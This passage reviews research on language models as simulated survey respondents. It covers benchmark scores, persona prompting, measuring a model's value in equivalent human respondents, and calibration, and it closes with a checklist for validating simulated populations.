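The ranking of models can depend on the method. OLMo-2-7B came closest to human answers in Lutz and colleagues' persona tests, but the post-trained OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4 in SimBench. So SimBench scores may be rising mainly because larger assistants know more about groups of people, and a simulated population made of persona prompts could improve much less.

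Practitioners' reports on simulated individuals are less encouraging than the benchmark. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that newer and bigger models did not improve their simulated copies of real respondents. The copies came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on less familiar questions. The survey firm Verasight, which published the report, has a commercial interest in the answer.

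### Consensus, disagreement and smaller groups

Post-training helps most on questions where people agree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how divided people were, measured by entropy from 0 to 1. On questions near consensus, post-training added as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8.

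For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. The Sunday-shops question, at 60% to 40%, is well inside the range where post-training does harm, as are many questions that pollsters care about.

In a statistical analysis, post-training directly raised the score by 6.5 points but lowered it by 1.7 points by making the predictions less varied. Hu and colleagues attribute the direct gain to better instruction-following, though some of it probably comes from letting post-trained models state percentages.

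They attribute the lost variety to the training objectives. A base model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to something that people do write, so it learns to cover every common answer. Reinforcement learning instead lets it settle on the best-rewarded answer. This may also be why the more responsive models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison needed calibration.

Other kinds of post-training avoid some of this loss. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, kept more of the base model's ability on questions that divide people, but it scored 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version. Training on more closely related data can matter more than model size. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters matched human response distributions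 12% and 13% better than GPT-4o.

Describing a narrower group usually made the match worse. When Hu and colleagues added one attribute to the description, the five leading models' scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The drop was 1.2 points for gender, 1.5 for age, 5.0 for politics and 9.9 for religious practice. These losses are probably near the upper end, because they chose questions on which groups differ a lot.

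Simulated answers also match some groups better than others within countries that are well represented in the training text. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated copies of US respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. The average match for Canada or the United States can therefore improve while simulated answers still match some people there poorly.

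### Telling a model to behave like a participant

SimBench scores were higher for stated opinions than for choices, and often below zero for traits that developers discourage, such as a manipulative personality. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match people better when the prompt tells them they are an ordinary person in an experiment, using a game where participants choose their own goals.

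Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur on a potion-brewing game. The player is an apprentice alchemist who starts without knowing the recipes for six potions, each of which needs two or four ingredients in the right order. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. A surprise test then covers all six potions, so a player who kept brewing the first one that worked will do badly.

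People got 40% of their recipes right while learning and 64% in the test. They varied widely, and many practised the potions in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while learning but much worse in the test, because they tended to repeat an easy potion they had already solved. Gemini explored more and chose goals most like people's, but its test scores were nearly perfect and did not vary as widely as people's. Claude and Centaur did poorly throughout. On a combined measure of behaviour, every model's runs were further from the nearest person than people were from each other.

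Molinaro and colleagues then told Gemini and GPT-5 to act as human participants and described the original experiment, including that the participants were university students. The prompt had small and inconsistent effects. Gemini became less repetitive than people and rotated through the potions more regularly than before, overshooting human behaviour in both respects.

When GPT-5.4 played the original on-screen version, the conclusions stayed the same, so the text format does not explain the gap. Step-by-step reasoning raised the models' success rate during learning above the human level and made their scores more uniform. A more capable model can therefore be a worse simulation of people where they make mistakes, unless it can also reproduce those mistakes.

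This is a limited test of persona prompting because it covers only two models and one game, and every run received the same general description of a student participant. Human players differ in patience, curiosity and memory, and the study does not show whether 175 different personas would have produced a more human range of choices.

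## What stronger models are worth as survey respondents

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang and colleagues measure a model's accuracy as the number of human respondents needed to match it. A survey organisation can use this number to judge how many interviews a model could save, which it can't do with a SimBench score of 40.8. The strongest current models are worth a few dozen people when they estimate the opinions of a whole population, and considerably more when the prompt includes real answers from the same survey. The older models that researchers have tested on individuals were poor at predicting a particular person's answers.

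### Counting a model in respondents

If a researcher asks n random people whether shops should close on Sundays, the result will differ from the true figure by chance. Let θ_k be the true share of the population that chooses option k. The expected squared error, added up over the options, is V / n, where

V = Σ θ_k (1 − θ_k).

For a 60–40 split, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

A model's estimate also has an error. If G is its average squared error over many questions, the model is worth r respondents when r random people would do equally well on average:

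r = V / G.

Suppose a model typically misses by 10 percentage points on questions that split 60–40. Its squared error is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, so it is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

To combine the model with real interviews, a researcher can treat its estimate c as the average answer of r extra people. If x̄ is the result from the n real ones, the combined estimate is

(n · x̄ + r · c) / (n + r).

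When the sample is independent of the model, this is the best weighting, and on average it is as accurate as surveying n + r people. The researcher doesn't need to know r exactly. Any weight up to 2r gives a lower mean squared error than ignoring the model, and a weight of 3r gives an error at most 12.5% higher than ignoring it.

Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The weakest, the small open model OLMo-3-7B, was worth 6 respondents. The frontier models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were worth 21 and 23, so the best model was worth only about 17 more respondents than the weakest. Where real answers to the same question from another population existed, they were worth 10 respondents, more than any of the five open models.

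On 250 questions from polls conducted after their training, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. Most of those polls come from the United States and western Europe, where the models do better. Memorisation probably inflates some of the results on older polls. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes.

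The table shows what a model worth 23 respondents adds to surveys of different sizes, for a question that splits 60–40.

| People interviewed | Standard error, people only | Standard error with the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | 7.5 points | 32% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 4.4 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.55 points | 1.53 points | 1% |

The model helps a small pilot and makes almost no difference to a national poll. The third column averages over many questions, but the model's error on any one question is fixed. For Claude Fable 5.2, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the total squared error. If the model misses by 30 points on a question, adding it to a survey of 100 people shifts the result by 5.6 points, which is more than the survey's standard error.

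The models in this test estimated percentages directly rather than playing individual people. Bang and colleagues also tried averaging the answers of 16 personas. With that method, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 20 to 16. A panel of 16 personas is small, but there was no sign that persona prompts draw out knowledge about the public that a direct question misses.

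### Why further models add so little

Combined with the best weights, the 16 models were worth 25 respondents. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been worth 207, the sum of their separate values. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two strong models is weak evidence that either is right.

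For two equally accurate models whose errors have correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the worth of one model by

2 / (1 + ρ).

The worth doubles when ρ = 0 but rises by only 11% when ρ = 0.8, which is near the top of the range for GPT and Claude models of similar strength.

Researchers can use shared errors to correct a model's estimate when they know the true answer to a related question. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of a town wants shops closed on Sundays and 58% wants cinemas closed, but a survey finds that the true figure for cinemas is 50%. The cinema estimate was 8 points too high, so the shop estimate is probably too high as well. Subtracting 8 points from it gives 62%. If the true figure for shops is 60%, this correction reduces the error from 10 points to 2, whereas averaging the original estimate with a second model's estimate of 68% would reduce it only to 9.

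When the errors on the two questions are equally large, this correction multiplies the model's worth by

1 / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is now the correlation between one model's errors on the two questions. At 0.8, the worth rises two and a half times. Below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate worse.

Bang and colleagues got similar benefits by including real results for other questions from the same survey in the prompt. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents, and adding twelve other models raised this to 33. Showing Claude the results for three other questions raised its worth to 38 respondents, and showing it half the survey, about 29 questions, raised it to 50. The gain was largest when the prompt included results for a closely related question, such as another politician's favourability rating.

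Part of the gain may come from learning about the poll's sample rather than the public. If a sample happens to lean left, the model can infer this from the other answers and use it to predict the missing one. This would help explain why 29 answers from other pollsters in the same week barely improved predictions.

Asking real people a question is still better than inferring the answer from other questions. Asking every question, with 50 interviews for each, and adding Claude Fable 5.2's estimates was worth 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions and having the model fill in the rest was worth 72. Estimates for the questions people answered became very accurate, but larger errors on the other questions outweighed the gain.

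### Small groups

Survey organisations often struggle to interview enough people from small groups, so simulating them is attractive. Bang and colleagues tested this on twenty groups defined by characteristics such as age, education, party and ideology. Using the survey's overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as interviewing 15 members of the group. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as interviewing 27 members when it had no real data, and 163 when the prompt included the overall result.

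Most of that increase comes from the arithmetic in the cinema example. If 60% of all people want the shops closed, and the model puts churchgoers 15 points above its own estimate for all people, the corrected estimate for churchgoers is 75%. This calculation alone raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 to 116.

The figure of 163 respondents is an average over the groups and doesn't make the group samples redundant. The poll interviews roughly 170 Black and 200 Hispanic respondents a week, while the model was worth 103 and 118 respondents for those groups. For broad groups such as men and women, the poll's overall result alone was worth 179 respondents, while the best model without that result was worth 34.

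A model seems to need some capability to use the overall result well. In a separate test on Democrats, Republicans and independents, the overall result alone was worth 11 respondents. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were worth only 3 to 9 after seeing it, so they made a usable estimate worse. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 128.

### Predictions for each person

A model that adds 23 respondents matters less as the survey grows. Predictions for individual people can give a benefit that grows with the survey, as Wei and Zhu (2026) show in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. Their method, prediction-powered inference, combines a survey with a much larger census file that records people's age, education and so on but not their opinions. A model predicts the answer of everyone in both. The estimate is

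average prediction in the census file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey.

Suppose the model's predictions average 70% yes in the census file and 71% among the survey's respondents, but only 60% of those respondents actually said yes. The predictions for the respondents are 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 11% = 59%. Even a badly biased model doesn't bias this estimate, as long as the census file and the survey represent the same population.

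The survey now has to measure only the variation that the predictions miss. If they explain a share R² of the differences between people, and the census file is very large, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 − R²).

With an R² of 0.10, a survey of 1,000 respondents becomes worth about 1,111, more than the 1,023 from adding a simulator worth 23 respondents. For a survey of 100, adding the simulator gives the larger total, 123 compared with about 111.

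Wei and Zhu tested this on 83 questions from two American surveys about opinions and health. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. How much language models can add depends on how well they distinguish one respondent from another.

### Three per cent of individual differences

An average can be accurate even if nearly every individual prediction is wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how well models predict the ways individuals differ from the average. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then squared the correlation between the remainders. Without the subtraction, a model could appear to predict individuals well just by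 predicting which statements are popular.

The paper's main data came from a set of studies in which GPT-4.1 received a long record of each participant's earlier survey answers and predicted their answers to new questions. In the first version of the paper, the predictions explained 3.05% of the individual differences, compared with a benchmark of 53.6% from people who answered the same questions twice. The revised version reports 4.44% and 61.2%, based on the setting that the original researchers used for their main analysis.

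The benchmark is the share of individual differences that was stable over about four weeks. The rest is noise that no model could predict. This is a demanding standard because even people's own earlier answers contain noise, and explain only about 37% (0.612²) of the differences between people's later answers. The benchmark and the 4.44% also come from different questionnaires. On the one that people answered twice, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28% of the differences.

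The profiles did help. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned them at random 10,000 times, the predictions never explained more than 0.03%. But of the 61.2% that was stable, only 6.4 percentage points reflected a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 54.8 reflected reactions to specific questions, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of that part. It did much better on policy questions than on the others, probably because the profiles contained more about politics.

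The usual accuracy score doesn't reveal this failure. On the same questionnaire, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's answers 89% as accurately as people reproduced their own. Predicting the average answer of everyone else, with no information about the person, reached 93%. The average also beat the language model in the other three datasets, including one with GPT-3's predictions from the original silicon-sampling work. But a researcher with a new question doesn't have that average, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is worthless.

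Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers brought the spread of its predictions closer to the human spread but made it worse at telling people apart. The other models in the main analysis were GPT-3 and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so it is still unclear whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is any better at telling people apart.

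### When a persona has something to say

A persona can help only if the facts in it are related to the answer. Hu and Collier measured the strength of that relation among people in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024). In ten datasets where people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness, facts like age, gender and political attitudes explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. Similar facts explained 72% of the variance in the 2012 American presidential vote, so voting was an unusually favourable first test for silicon sampling.

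Hu and Collier gave models personas from an American election survey and had them answer 42 questions. The models predicted individual answers better on questions where the persona variables explained more of the variance in people's answers. One of the best models with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variance that the variables explained, and models with 7 and 13 billion did much worse. When the variables explained less than 10% of the variance, the personas barely improved even the large models' predictions. A stronger model makes better use of the facts in a persona, but only when those facts help predict people's answers.

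The benefit of a demographic persona can be small, as Taday Morocho and colleagues found in a test using the World Values Survey. The test covered more than 70,000 pairings of an American respondent with one of 31 questions. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the respondent's.

| Method | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
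| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Results on most questions hardly changed, but a few changed a lot, and the largest shifts were usually in groups with few respondents. With the persona, Llama-2-13B did better on people with little education and worse on those with higher education, so the average can stay the same even when the model gets different people wrong.

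Exact agreement is a poor test of a simulated population. If 60% of a town wants the shops closed, a model that always answers yes agrees with 60% of individuals, while one that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the town's split but agrees with only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them. A persona might make the population more realistic while this score stays the same or falls. Both models tested are also small, and one is very old.

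Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared whole distributions of answers and found a consistent benefit. They used American and German data from four surveys and tested six Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each survey they chose twenty questions, ten that divided people sharply and ten that produced near-consensus. They built personas from five other survey answers, selected in several ways.

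Choosing the five answers most strongly correlated with the target question worked best. Asking the language model to choose the most useful answers worked less well, although its training data presumably included a good deal of social science. Larger models chose more consistently when they picked five from the full list, but their choices weren't necessarily good.

Personas worked better on the divisive questions than on the near-consensus ones. The pattern was the opposite without personas, which makes sense because a model that always gives its default answer can match a near-unanimous public but not a divided one.

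To find the attributes that correlate with an answer, a researcher needs people who have already given that answer. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using existing data on the same question or a similar one. A small pilot survey could also work, but with few respondents, some of the strongest correlations will be due to chance.

Adding detail to a persona doesn't help if the detail comes from the wrong source. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Łajewska and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. These rarely beat a prompt that stated a single demographic fact, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, the average mismatch with the human answers, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.151 for the single fact, 0.163 for the shopping personas, and 0.169 for both the film-review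 personas and a prompt with no description.

This was partly because the model had to guess each shopper's age or party and often put people in the wrong group. The results improved substantially when Lee and colleagues supplied the true demographics. Personas written from answers to the target survey did better on its remaining questions, and improved as the model was given more of those answers.

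### Value personas and too little spread

Values correlate with many attitudes. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) tests personas built from real World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. Each persona describes in plain language how one respondent answered questions about tradition, religion, self-expression and similar matters. Twelve models then answered other questions from the survey as these people.

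For most combinations of model and country, value personas brought answers closer to the national average than demographic personas or a country name did. The largest gains were in countries that are rare in training text, such as Ghana. Model size had no clear effect when the prompt gave only a country, but larger models tended to do better with demographic or value personas. Larger models also benefited more from the persona in Hu and Collier's election questions.

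The simulated answers still varied too little, even with value personas. The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, T, which replaces each answer's probability p_k with one proportional to p_k^(1/T). But this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The study therefore adds a second factor:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β · s_k),

where s_k is the position of answer k on the scale, and β takes whatever value restores the original average. The table applies both versions to an invented persona with T = 2.

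| Probability of each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 4% | 15% | 60% | 20% | 3.94 | 0.77 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.2% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 23.4% | 3.66 | 1.10 |
| With the second factor | 2.6% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 42.6% | 31.6% | 3.94 | 0.99 |

For each question, the researchers fitted T on all the other questions and then applied it to that one. The simulated distributions came much closer to the human ones, and the averages stayed the same by design.

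The correction does not help with yes-or-no questions, because the average already determines both percentages. It also treats each question separately, so it can't repair unrealistic combinations of answers or give the model new information about a person. The paper warns that better population averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

### Checking a simulation before using it

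The checks needed depend on what the simulation is for. Estimating a national average requires less checking than comparing groups, and making predictions about one customer or voter requires evidence that almost no current study provides. A reasonable procedure for a simulated population has five steps.

1. Set aside real answers from the people the simulation should represent, on questions similar to the new ones. Estimates of a model's worth travel imperfectly. When Bang and colleagues estimated r from other surveys, the typical estimate was 84% of the true value, but the range was 7% to 203%. Adding the model still improved small samples in every combination of model and survey they tried.

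2. Run the same questions without a persona, in the same answer format, as Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend. Compare both versions with the simplest real data available, too. In the weekly American poll, the previous result for a repeated question was worth 286 respondents, while the best model without that result was worth 86.

3. Vary the wording. Since changes of format can matter more than paraphrases, at least one version should introduce the person differently, for instance through an interview, and another should reverse the answer options. Report the range of results and not only the version that fits best.

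4. Compare the spread of answers with the human spread, question by question, and check whether differences between groups point the right way. Calibration can correct an exaggerated gap, but not a reversed one. If the analysis relates one answer to another, the correlations between questions need the same check, because persona collapse can distort them even when every total is right.

5. Repeat all of this when the model changes, even if the new one is stronger. Bang and colleagues gave two Claude models the overall results of polls and asked for the answers of groups. On the twenty groups in the weekly poll, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was worth 87 respondents and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was worth 51. On party groups in a different set of polls, Sonnet was worth 26, with a wide margin of error, and Haiku 55.
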